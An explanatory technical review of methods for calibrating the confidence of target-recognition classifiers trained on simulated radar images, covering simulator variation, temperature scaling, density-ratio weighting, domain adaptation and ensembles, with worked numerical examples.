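In a second test, Kim and colleagues placed the measured vehicles on patches of ground from other measured MSTAR images, and the eight networks still reached 88% to 94%. Both tests use SAMPLE's closely matched 3D models, so they test the effects of errors in the ground more than those of errors in the vehicle.

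Random changes to one simulator's images can't fully correct an approximation that affects all of them. In October 2025, Camus and colleagues therefore trained on images from both MOCEM and Salsa, hoping the two simulators' errors would partly balance out. Accuracy on MSTAR reached almost 88%, 1.6 percentage points more than with Salsa alone. During training, they also varied the resolution, ground brightness, sensor noise and vehicle position, and deleted some of the brightest points. They mention similar results in a test with other vehicles and another radar, where the developers never saw the measured images, but they give no figures.

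In August 2026, Camus and colleagues varied the electromagnetic couplings, the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground. They simulated every training image on nine kinds of rough ground and picked one version at random each time the network used that image. Single networks averaged 86.5% on MSTAR, and an ensemble of five reached 87%. Training on the best single type of ground works almost as well, but an engineer without measured images can't know which type that is.

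Neither study measured calibration, but the 2026 results suggest how large the remaining error could be. Camus and colleagues also tested their networks on new simulated images, adding small misleading disturbances to imitate the difference from measured ones. Accuracy on these was 93.6%, about 7 percentage points higher than on MSTAR. A calibration fitted on such images could therefore leave confidence about 7 points too high on measured images, unless the networks' scores were also lower there.

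### Calibrating on harder images

The same idea of variation applies to the calibration set. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, fit the calibration on deliberately damaged images:

1. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the clean calibration set, and choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels from there down to guessing.
2. For each level, find the strength of random noise that lowers accuracy to that level.
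3. Combine the ten noisy copies of the calibration set and fit temperature scaling, isotonic regression or another method to all of them.

They tested this on 11 networks for ordinary photographs, using distortions absent from the calibration set, such as rotation, blur and fog. Isotonic regression improved for all 11, and its average ECE for the widely used ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, fell from 0.142 to 0.037. Temperature scaling improved for nine networks but worsened for the other two, in one case from 0.045 to 0.093. The method also helped on real photographs of objects from unusual angles and against new backgrounds.

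On undamaged photographs, a temperature fitted this way was about as bad as no calibration, because the same temperature had to be used for all images, from clean to nearly unrecognisable. Isotonic regression largely avoided this problem.

The method implicitly assumes how hard the measured images will be to classify. If a classifier of ten vehicle types gets 98% of clean simulated images right, the ten accuracy levels run from 98% down to 10% and average 54%. If its accuracy on measured images is 87%, the calibration could make its confidence much too low.

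Noise is also a poor test of a network trained on noisy images. Rainey and colleagues' 50 networks averaged 94% accuracy on held-out simulated images with the same noise as in training, but 79% on measured images. Calibrating on those simulated images could therefore leave confidence 15 percentage points too high on measured ones. An engineer should instead reserve some kinds of variation for calibration, such as one type of ground, a 3D model from another source or a second simulator. The network may lose some accuracy because it doesn't train on those images.

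### Road scenes in generated weather

Realistic changes of condition may represent the difference between simulated and measured images better than noise does. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) studied 40 networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a collection of European street photographs. The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn Cityscapes label maps into pictures, then used it to produce streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness, as well as Indian streets. Each picture followed an existing label map, so nobody had to label it.

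They fitted temperatures on the generated images for each condition and tested them on real photographs of that condition:

| Real condition | Share of networks whose ECE fell |
|---|---|
| India | 72.5% |
| Fog | 92.5% |
| Rain | 100% |
| Snow | 95% |
| Night | 90% |

These shares count any improvement over no calibration, however small. Labelled real photographs of the new condition generally gave better results, while ordinary Cityscapes photographs gave clearly worse ones.

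An engineer may not know which condition to expect, so the researchers also fitted temperatures on a mixture of 28 places, seasons and kinds of weather. This worked about as well as fitting them on the matching condition. When they left rain out of the mixture, every network they tested still improved on real rain. But the mixture still contained clouds, hurricanes and tornadoes, so rain was not entirely new.

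Conditions are less favourable for a target classifier, because the street networks had trained on real photographs and the image generator, unlike a radar simulator, had learned from real pictures of snow and night. Physical simulation can still be useful, although the evidence here concerns accuracy rather than confidence. Across the street networks, accuracy on images from a physics-based fog simulator correlated with accuracy on real fog at 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the standard image generator and 0.89 for a larger one.

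### A temperature for each image

When calibration images come from several known conditions, an engineer can do better than combine them all and fit one temperature. The multi-domain temperature scaling that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022 has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature $T_k$ for each condition $k$.
2. Take the network's internal description of each calibration image, the list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that feeds its last layer. Find the weights $\theta$ that best predict an image's temperature from these numbers:

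$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_k \sum_i \bigl(\theta \cdot \phi(x_{ik}) - T_k\bigr)^2$$

3. For a new image, calculate the temperature $\hat\theta \cdot \phi(x)$ and divide the scores by it.

The engineer doesn't need to know which condition a new image comes from. The formula can give a temperature near or below zero for an unusual image, so a lower limit is advisable.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on conditions that were not in the calibration set. The figures are the average ECE per condition for one type of network:

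| Images | No calibration | One temperature | Temperature for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Microscope images of cells | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Landmark photographs | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

For the corrupted photographs, the calibration set contained the mildest and strongest corruptions, and the test set contained those in between. A measured radar image may well fall outside the range of the simulated conditions, which is a harder test.

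Yu and colleagues also derive a bound on the error under a new condition. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference between the fitted calibration and the best possible one. Leaving out a term for the limited number of images, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{new}} \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k\,\varepsilon_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \lambda$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ describe the mixture of known conditions that best matches the new condition, $d$ is the remaining difference between the images from the mixture and those from the new condition, and $\lambda$ is the error that even the best shared calibration would make on both together. Labelled simulated images can provide the errors $\varepsilon_k$. Estimating $d$ requires measured images, which must also be labelled to estimate $\lambda$.

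### An example with three simulated conditions

This example returns to the classifier that chooses between two vehicle types. On simulated images like those in training, its margin (the difference between its two scores) is 4 and its accuracy is 98%. The engineer has kept two other conditions, a new type of ground and a second simulator, out of training. Each condition has a single margin, so the earlier formula gives the best temperature for each. The bottom row shows the measured images, which the engineer doesn't have.

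| Condition | Margin | Accuracy | Best $T$ | Confidence with one $T$ | Confidence with predicted $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ground | 4.0 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| New ground | 3.5 | 0.92 | 1.43 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Second simulator | 3.2 | 0.80 | 2.31 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Measured images | 3.0 | 0.60 | 7.4 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Fitting one temperature to equal numbers of images from the three simulated conditions gives 1.57. Confidence on the measured images is then 27 percentage points too high, compared with 35 for a temperature fitted only on familiar ground.

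The last column uses a simple version of the method by Yu and colleagues, with the margin as the only feature. The straight line that best fits the three temperatures is $T = 7.01 - 1.52\,m$. The temperatures it gives bring confidence to within about 3 points of accuracy on each simulated condition. For the measured images, the line gives a temperature of 2.45, which is far below the ideal 7.4 but reduces the error to 17 points.

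The spread from 1.03 to 2.31 indicates that calibration depends on details of the simulation. The engineer can measure how much by leaving one condition at a time out of the fit and testing on it. A temperature fitted on the two types of ground is 1.25, and it gives a confidence of 0.93 on the second simulator's images, where accuracy is 0.80. A change of simulator alone can therefore make confidence 13 points too high. The change to measured images could cause a smaller or larger error.

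If overconfidence is the greater danger, the engineer can use the highest of the three temperatures, 2.31. Confidence on the measured images is then 0.79, still 19 points too high. However, if measured images turned out to be as easy to classify as familiar simulated ones, confidence would be 13 points too low.

### Errors that all the simulated images share

Varied conditions improve calibration only if they resemble the real errors. In the example, the predicted temperature helps because the measured images continue the pattern of the simulated ones, with lower margins where accuracy is lower. A wrong 3D model can break that pattern. If the simulated T-62 has a misplaced part, the classifier may label measured T-72s as T-62s with a full margin of 4. At 60% accuracy, the line would then predict a temperature of 0.93 and a confidence of 0.99, which is 39 points too high. None of the results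 on simulated images would change.

Using two simulators doesn't protect against errors in the 3D models if both use the same models, as MOCEM and Salsa did in the 2025 study. A small spread in the best temperatures would then show only that the two simulators give similar results from the same inaccurate models. Camus and colleagues plan to rotate turrets and add or remove parts such as fuel tanks, which would cover some of these errors. An engineer could also commission a second 3D model from someone who hasn't seen the first, though both modelers may miss the same details if they work from the same few photographs.

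A test for unusual images cannot replace checking the classifier against labelled measured images. Rainey and colleagues flagged an image as an outlier if the network's internal representation of it was far from those of noisy simulated reference images. Across the four networks they examined closely, the test flagged 48% to 92% of the clean simulated images, which the networks classified with 91% to 99% accuracy. It flagged only 16% to 32% of the measured images, which they classified with 69% to 87% accuracy.

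## Correcting confidence with unlabelled measured images

An engineer may have thousands of unlabelled measured images from a single flight. The engineer can't measure the classifier's accuracy without labels, but can check what the sensor usually records, for example mostly front views on dark ground, and give similar simulated images more weight when fitting the calibration. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from civilian images, and only some of it tests calibration moved from simulated to real images.

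### Replacing measured labels with weights

Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the log loss or squared error of the classifier's probabilities for an image $x$ with true label $y$. The engineer wants its average over measured images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{real}}[\ell] = \int \sum_y \ell(x,y)\; p_{\mathrm{real}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{real}}(x)\,dx$$

Estimating this directly takes measured labels. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show how two assumptions remove the need for them. The first is covariate shift, which lets $p_{\mathrm{sim}}(y \mid x)$ take the place of $p_{\mathrm{real}}(y \mid x)$. The second is overlap: the simulator must be able to produce every image that the sensor can produce. It is then safe to multiply and divide by $p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)$:

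$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{real}}[\ell] = \int \sum_y \frac{p_{\mathrm{real}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)}\,\ell(x,y)\; p_{\mathrm{sim}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}[\,w(x)\,\ell(x,y)\,]$$

The weight $w(x) = p_{\mathrm{real}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{sim}}(x)$, called the density ratio, is how much more likely the image $x$ is among measured images than among simulated ones. Computing the right-hand side requires only labelled simulated images and their weights.

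In the earlier example, the classifier was right on 60% of front views and 100% of side views, and front views made up half of the simulated images and 90% of the measured ones. Front views therefore get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and side views get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy on simulated images is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.64, the same as the accuracy on measured images. Fitting the calibration to the weighted images lowers confidence from 0.8 to 0.64 without using any measured labels.

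The identity holds for any average over individual images. ECE is not such an average, because it compares accuracy with confidence within groups of images. The engineer can still weight each image's contribution to its group and then calculate ECE as usual.

### Estimating the weights

Nobody can write down how likely a simulator or a sensor is to produce a particular image, so the weights have to come from data. The usual method is to train a second classifier, a separator, to tell simulated images from measured ones. Let $g(x)$ be the probability it gives to "simulated". If it trained on equal numbers of both, Bayes' rule gives

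$$w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{g(x)}$$

A simulated image that the separator rates as equally likely to be simulated or measured has $g = 0.5$ and a weight of 1. A simulated image that it classifies as measured, with $g = 0.1$, gets a weight of 9, and an obviously simulated image, with $g = 0.99$, gets a weight of about 0.01.

Pampari and Ermon train the separator on a network's internal features instead of on pixels, because the simulated and measured sets overlap more in those features and the weights are less extreme. The covariate shift assumption must then hold for the features. It can fail if they leave out the detail that distinguishes a T-72 from a T-62, because the same feature values can correspond to different probabilities of each tank in the two sets.

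### When a thousand images are worth twelve

A weighted average is less precise than a plain one, because a few images can dominate it. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted images that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose 990 of 1,000 simulated images have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten have a weight of 90. The weights add up to 999 and their squares to about 81,010, so the effective sample size is 999²/81,010, or about 12. The ten heavily weighted images have 90% of the total weight, and if the classifier gets one of them wrong, the weighted accuracy drops by 9 percentage points. If the ten are neighbouring views of one vehicle, even 12 is too high an estimate of the effective sample size.

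The weights in this example correspond to a separator that gives the 990 images a 91% probability of being simulated and the other ten a 1% probability. It would classify about 95% of all images correctly, counting the simulated and measured sets equally. This accuracy is possible only if most simulated images look unlike anything the sensor records. The few exceptions must then represent nearly all the measured images, which makes the calibration less reliable.

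Simulated and measured radar images may be easy to separate because of differences unrelated to the vehicles. In SAMPLE, the simulated ground is smooth and uniform and looks different from the measured ground. A separator that uses this difference will produce extreme weights even if the simulated vehicles match the measured ones perfectly.

If the separation is complete, the effective sample size can be misleading, so an engineer should also check the average weight. Suppose the separator gives every simulated image a 99% probability of being simulated. All the weights are then about 0.01, and the formula returns the full 1,000 because they are equal. Correct weights average 1 when the simulated images cover everything the sensor records, so an average of 0.01 suggests that they cover about 1% of it.

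Even good weights can't help if the classifier makes no mistakes on the simulated calibration images. Its weighted accuracy is then 100% whatever the weights are, and the fitted temperature still goes to zero. If the classifier is 98% accurate on simulated images and 60% accurate on measured ones, the misclassified 2% would need 40% of the total weight for the weighted accuracy to match the measured accuracy. Their weights would have to average 20 times the overall mean. That is possible only if the simulated images the classifier gets wrong are the ones that look most like measured images.

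### Tests of weighted calibration

Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with correct weights. They took pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and changed the ratio between the two classes, for example from 1:4 in the calibration set to 4:1 in the test set. In that case, the ordinary temperature gave an ECE of 0.124, the weighted temperature 0.030, and a temperature fitted on labelled images with the test ratio 0.027. But when they added enough noise to the weights, weighted calibration became worse than no calibration.

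Estimated weights are noisy too. Office-Home shows 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles (art, clip art, product pictures and photographs), which gives 12 pairs of different training and test styles. Weighting lowered the ECE of temperature scaling in six pairs and raised it in the other six. With a version of Platt scaling that fits many more parameters, weighting helped in 11 pairs and made no difference in the last.

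*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) adds a step that increases the overlap between the two sets. The method trains the network's features so that the separator can no longer tell the sets apart, then trains a new separator on those features to get the weights. The table shows the ECE in four of the paper's tests. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and the last row uses the Office-31 pictures from a DSLR camera and from Amazon.

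| Trained on → used on | No calibration | Temperature | Weighted temperature | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR → Amazon | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weighting alone greatly improved calibration in the first row and worsened it in the next two. From MNIST to SVHN, most images had weights close to zero, and the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.09. Park and colleagues suggest that poor estimates for the few relevant images then spoil the calibration, the same problem as in the earlier example where a thousand weighted images counted as only twelve.

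In the last row, the ordinary temperature nearly doubled the error, and weighting barely changed that. The classifier was right on only 30% of the Amazon pictures, so the figures imply that calibration raised its average confidence from about 0.65 to 0.96. The calibration set had only 74 pictures, and the network most likely got nearly all of them right, leaving almost no mistakes to weight.

### TransCal and simulated objects

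*Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) proposes TransCal, which keeps a few large weights from dominating the estimate. It replaces each weight $w$ with $w^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and chooses $\lambda$ and the temperature together to minimize the weighted ECE. In the example with 1,000 images, $\lambda = 0.5$ changes the weights from 0.1 and 90 to about 0.32 and 9.5. The effective sample size rises from 12 to 167, which makes the estimate less variable. However, the ten images that resemble measured ones now carry only 23% of the weight instead of 90%, so the estimate is a more biased measure of the ECE on measured images.

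TransCal also reduces chance variation by using averages known in advance. Correct weights average 1, so a calibration set whose weights average 1.2 contains too many heavily weighted images by chance, and TransCal adjusts the estimated error to compensate. It makes a similar adjustment using the classifier's accuracy on the source images.

The tests included VisDA, which goes from simulated objects to real photographs. The networks had already trained on both kinds of image, without labels for the photographs, using two methods known as MDD and MCD:

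| Calibration | ECE, MDD network | ECE, MCD network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Temperature fitted on simulated images | 0.291 | 0.232 |
| Weighting by Park and colleagues | 0.304 | 0.229 |
| TransCal | 0.161 | 0.078 |
| Temperature fitted on labelled real photographs | 0.074 | 0.018 |

These are the best simulated-to-real results for weighting, and they were achieved without any real labels. The weights can't explain all of the gain, because the earlier weighting method did no better than ordinary temperature scaling. Much of the gain must come from TransCal's other changes. Its ECE was still at least twice that achieved by calibrating with labelled photographs.

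Wang and colleagues warn that the method may fall short when the two sets remain very different after training, when either set is small, or when the class proportions change. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) support the first warning in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, where they applied TransCal to three networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. The ECE rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for one network and fell from 0.68 to 0.59 and from 0.81 to 0.73 for the other two. They were promoting a rival method, but the 2024 comparison on several datasets, described earlier, also found that weighting methods gained little.

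### More accurate, and more confident when wrong

Unlabelled measured images can also be used to train the classifier itself. Training on labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another, known as domain adaptation, can cut a classifier's errors considerably, but it can also make its confidence less reliable. Wang and colleagues compared networks on Office-Home and found that accuracy and ECE rose together, from a network trained only on labelled source images to MDD, the most accurate method. They found the same on two other datasets, but none of the three contains simulated images.

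Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw a related effect in networks that learned from computer-game images of streets and then labelled the pixels of real street photographs. With one common type of network, a better adaptation method raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 48% to 64% and lowered the overall ECE from 0.049 to 0.035, but it also raised the average confidence on mislabelled pixels from 0.76 to 0.86. Better adaptation can therefore improve both accuracy and calibration while making the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

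Entropy minimisation penalises the network for spreading its probability over several classes on an unlabelled image, and self-training trains it on its own predictions as if they were correct. Both raise confidence whether or not the answer is right. Feature alignment has a similar weakness. It moves the features of measured images to where the simulated ones lie and the network is confident, but without labels there is no way to check that measured T-72s end up among simulated T-72s.

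An engineer who adapts a classifier should therefore recalibrate it instead of reusing the old temperature. All the difficulties described so far apply again, possibly with more overlap between the simulated and measured data but also with fewer mistakes on simulated images to learn from.

### Calibrating during adaptation

AUGCAL, the training method that Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared with temperature scaling, starts from a bound on the calibration loss $c$ on real images, which also assumes covariate shift:

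$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{real}}[c] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}[c^2], \qquad d_2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sim}}[w^2]$$

The quantity $d_2$ measures how far apart the two sets of images are. When the weights average 1, the effective sample size is the number of simulated images divided by $d_2$, which is 81 in the example with 1,000 images. The bound is a reason to reduce both of its terms, by making simulated images more like real ones and by calibrating the network on the simulated images. But it doesn't guarantee a small gap between confidence and accuracy, because $d_2$ is at least 1 and so the bound is never below 0.5. In the example the bound is above 40, although the gap can't exceed 1.

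To reduce the first term, AUGCAL randomly disturbs the fine detail of the simulated images. On VisDA this lowered one measure of their distance from the real photographs by 13%. For the second term, it adds a penalty to the usual losses for classification and adaptation:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda_1 L_{\mathrm{adapt}} + \lambda_2\,\Bigl|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{correct}_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{conf}_i\Bigr|$$

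Here $\mathrm{correct}_i$ is 1 if the network classifies the altered image $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{conf}_i$ is its confidence. The penalty is the gap between accuracy and average confidence in a batch of $n$ images. Its weight, $\lambda_2$, needs to be chosen with some care, because one street-scene network reached an overlap score of 70% with $\lambda_2 = 1$ but only 28% with $\lambda_2 = 100$.

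On VisDA, AUGCAL reduced the ECE on real photographs from 0.0767 to 0.0684 and average confidence in wrong answers from 0.89 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed just under 93%. The drop in ECE is less than twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is modest. For an older type of network, the ECE fell from 0.143 to 0.119, but accuracy rose from 81% to 84%, which alone could explain the lower ECE.

The penalty may do little to correct a target classifier's confidence. It compares confidence with accuracy on altered simulated images, so if the classifier gets nearly all of those right, the penalty pushes its confidence towards 1. For the penalty to help, the alterations have to be hard enough to cause mistakes.

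Dong and colleagues argue that calibration doesn't require the two sets of images to match. They prove that a calibration carries over under covariate shift if and only if images with the same scores have, on average, the same true class probabilities in both sets. For the confidence in the chosen class, this is the earlier condition that $a_{\mathrm{sim}}(s)$ equals $a_{\mathrm{real}}(s)$. Two sets can satisfy this condition even if they look quite different.

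Their method, Expectation Consistency Loss, turns the condition into a training target. An extra output of the network estimates the probability $r$ that its answer is correct. The loss then compares the average estimate for simulated and measured images in each confidence group $b$:

$$L_{\mathrm{ecl}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b^{\mathrm{real}}}{N^{\mathrm{real}}}\,\bigl|\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{sim}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{real}}\bigr|$$

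Suppose images with a confidence of about 0.9 have an average $r$ of 0.92 when simulated and 0.70 when measured. Training then changes the network so that images with different chances of being classified correctly no longer share the same confidence. The loss contains no density ratio, so no single image can get a very large weight.

The method reduced the ECE on house numbers from 0.62 to 0.22 for one network. For a network trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches, the ECE fell from 0.64 to 0.15, compared with 0.60 for TransCal. Accuracy never changed by much more than 2 percentage points in these tests. But using labelled images from the new source gave an ECE of about 0.01 in both cases. None of the tests used simulated images.

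The weak point is the extra output, which learns only from labelled source images and so may be as overconfident on measured images as the classifier. If so, $r$ will be about 0.9 in both sets and the loss will not correct the overconfidence.

### Radar images and the wrong 3D model

Simulated and measured radar images can overlap very little. *Exploring Effectiveness and Usability of Synthetic Sar Data in Real Classification Scenarios* (2023) trained a network on 1,080 simulated images of three vehicles, the ZSU-23, BRDM-2 and 2S1, and tested it on measured MSTAR images. The 3D models came from public databases, and the simulator treated every surface as bare metal, although the real vehicles were rusty. The network reached almost 100% accuracy on its training images but only about 70% on measured ones, and it mistook nearly every ZSU-23 for one other type. In a two-dimensional map of the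 network's features, the simulated and measured images formed separate groups. A separator would have distinguished them so easily that its weights would have been useless for correcting confidence.

Adapting the network with MDD brought the two groups together and raised accuracy to 83.7%. The ZSU-23 problem largely disappeared, although the network now mislabelled more vehicles of another type as ZSU-23s. The study doesn't report calibration error. MDD left an ECE of 0.305 on VisDA before calibration, so the gain in accuracy here doesn't show that the network's confidence became reliable.

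One class still matched less well than the others after adaptation, and the study attributes this to errors in the measurements of that class's 3D model. Such errors break the covariate shift assumption, and increasing the overlap between the simulated and measured data doesn't restore it.

The fuel barrel from the earlier example shows how this correction can fail. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish T-62s from T-72s, and in the simulated images only the T-62s have a barrel. The classifier learns to look for the barrel and gets 98% of simulated images right. The measured tanks all have barrels, and half of them are T-72s. Simulated images with a barrel then get a weight of 2 and those without get 0. Every check passes, because the weights average 1 and 1,000 simulated images still have an effective sample size of 500. The weighted accuracy is 98%, so the calibration leaves confidence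 at 0.98. But the classifier calls almost every measured tank a T-62, so it is right only about half the time.

The weights even make the calibration rely on images with barrels, where the simulator is most misleading. Feature alignment would have the same problem, because measured T-72s with barrels already look like simulated T-62s.

Covariate shift is a more reasonable assumption for viewing angle, ground brightness or the vehicle's position in the image, provided that the simulator covers the range of conditions in the measured images. An engineer can correct for some of these without a separator. For example, the file header of an MSTAR image gives the angle at which the radar looked down, so the engineer can count how often each angle occurs and weight the simulated images to match. This corrects for much less than a separator tries to, but it can't give a simulated image a large weight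 just because its ground looks realistic or its 3D model has a barrel.

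## Adding measured images to the training set

If a simulator puts fuel barrels only on T-62s, weighting can't correct the error, but an engineer who has a few labelled measured images of T-72s with barrels can add them to the training set as counterexamples, to reduce the classifier's mistakes. The radar studies that tried this on military vehicles report accuracy or the rejection of unknown vehicles, not calibration error, so the evidence on confidence comes from civilian images and, in places, from text and chemistry.

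### How far the first few images go

In 2021, Inkawhich and colleagues varied the share of measured images in SAMPLE's training set. Accuracy on measured test images was about 50% when the training set had no measured images, about 85% when they made up 5% of it, and above 90% when they made up 10% or more. The usual training set has 806 images, so 5% is about 40 images, or four per vehicle type.

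Accuracy also rises steeply at first in civilian tests. *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026) covers networks that read drawings of molecules. Each real training image replaced a rendered one, so the total stayed the same. Raising the share of real images to 5% gave about two thirds of the improvement seen at 70%, where accuracy was still rising slowly.

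The benefit of adding measured images depends on how much error remains after training on simulated ones. Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, added real photographs to images from a game engine. A small network that distinguishes cats from dogs improved from 64% to 89% with the best mixture. A large network trained on rendered images alone reached 96.4%, and adding real photographs raised this by only 0.1 points.

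SAMPLE probably overstates how much measured images would help in the field, because its measured training and test images show the same vehicles on the same ground, from elevation angles at most a few degrees apart. In the 2022 tests by Camus and colleagues, accuracy fell considerably between variants, so four images of one T-72 may help much less with another T-72.

To find the best share of measured images, an engineer should compare mixtures on measured images only. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) describes traffic detectors trained on simulated and real recordings from an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. On a validation set that was 47% simulated, balanced mixtures scored best and a mostly real training set did badly. On fully real test sets, performance rose with the share of real training data.

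Testing on simulated images alone can be even more misleading. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a network deliberately trained to classify generated pictures of big cats and bears correctly and real ones wrongly, which it largely did. With ordinary training, though, errors on generated and real pictures tended to rise and fall together, so simulated images give some indication of progress but are not enough to base the choice on.

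### Up to 250 measured images and 25 networks

Flynn and colleagues used SAMPLE+, the extended set with confusers, to test the effect of adding measured images. They added 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 measured images of the same 13 types, ten known and three confusers, to the simulated training images. The largest addition was about 19 images per type. For each amount, they trained 25 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting weights.

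The training loss treats known vehicles and confusers differently. Let $\phi$ be the list of 128 numbers that feeds the last layer, and $\lVert\phi\rVert$ its size, the square root of the sum of the squares. For an image of type $y$, with $C$ known types, the loss is

$$J = \begin{cases} -\ln p_y + \lambda\,\max(50 - \lVert\phi\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for a known vehicle} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{C}\displaystyle\sum_k \ln p_k + \lambda\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 & \text{for a confuser} \end{cases}$$

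Training makes the features of known vehicles large and those of confusers small. It also makes the classifier assign a confuser equal probabilities for all types. In use, the system rejects a vehicle as unknown if its features are smaller than a threshold.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this separation without requiring a fixed threshold. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen known vehicle has larger features than a randomly chosen confuser. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

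| | Accuracy on known vehicles, no measured images | Accuracy on known vehicles, 250 measured images | AUROC, no measured images | AUROC, 250 measured images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 43% | 86% | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Average of 25 | 35% | 92% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Learned combination of 25 | 33% | 92% | 0.81 | 0.95 |

Adding 250 measured images to the training set doubled a single network's accuracy and raised its AUROC by 0.09. The gain per image shrank as more were added. Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy by another 6 percentage points, but without measured images in the training set, averaging lowered accuracy by 8 points.

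Flynn and colleagues drew the measured training images from the collection and tested on all the others, so many test images are probably neighbouring views of training images, which makes the test easier than it looks. Accuracy was also much lower when the system had to reject confusers as well as name known vehicles. The average of 25 networks trained with 250 measured images got only 74% right in that case, mainly because it labelled many confusers as one of two known types.

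The paper's "Weighted Model Calibration" is a small additional network that learns to combine the raw scores of all 25 networks into one set of scores. Despite its name, it doesn't calibrate confidence in the sense used here. It is meant to give less influence to networks that make many confident mistakes. It can identify those networks only from images on which they make mistakes, and simulated images may show few of the mistakes that matter on measured ones. Without measured training images, it was less accurate on known vehicles than plain averaging, although it rejected more confusers. Flynn and colleagues also warn that the additional network can overfit when training data are limited.

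Flynn and colleagues do not report calibration error or average confidence, and neither the accuracy nor the AUROC shows whether the confidence values are right. The last layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, so doubling the features roughly doubles the differences between the raw scores, which raises confidence in the same way as halving the temperature. But if the features of every image double, the ranking of the images stays the same, and so does the AUROC. A loss that penalizes small features for known vehicles could therefore produce excessive confidence that neither measure would detect.

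### Why 25 networks can agree on a wrong answer

An error shared by most of the networks explains the loss from averaging better than randomness in their outputs, the explanation Flynn and colleagues give, because purely random errors tend to cancel in an average. All 25 networks learned from the same simulated images, and a different random start doesn't remove an error in those images. The single network trained without measured images also strongly favoured a few vehicle types, as you would expect from a shared error.

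An invented example with 100 measured images reproduces the reported accuracies. Without measured training images, 80% of the networks correctly classify each of 35 images. Only 23% correctly classify each of the other 65, and the other 77% all choose the same wrong type. A typical network is right on 0.80 × 35 + 0.23 × 65 = 43 images. The average of the networks follows the majority, so it is right on only the first 35.

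Now suppose that after training with 250 measured images, 92% of the networks are right on each of 92 test images and 20% are right on each of the remaining eight. A typical network then classifies about 86 of the 100 images correctly, and averaging the networks' outputs raises that to 92.

The example can be extended to confidence. Assume that every network has a confidence of 0.95 in its choice and that only two types compete for each image. Flynn and colleagues average the raw scores before applying the softmax, which gives these results:

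| Training | One network: accuracy | One network: confidence | Average of 25: accuracy | Average of 25: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images only | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| With 250 measured images | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

When the training set includes measured images, averaging the networks removes the 9 points of overconfidence. When it contains only simulated images, averaging lowers confidence by 11 points and accuracy by 8, so overconfidence falls by only 3 points, to 49. Networks trained only on simulated images share the same simulation error, so agreement among 25 of them does not confirm that a classification is correct.

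Many other divisions of the images would fit the reported accuracies equally well. Part of the drop from 43% to 35% may also be due to chance, because the 43% comes from a single network, and accuracy varied widely among Rainey and colleagues' 50 copies of the same network.

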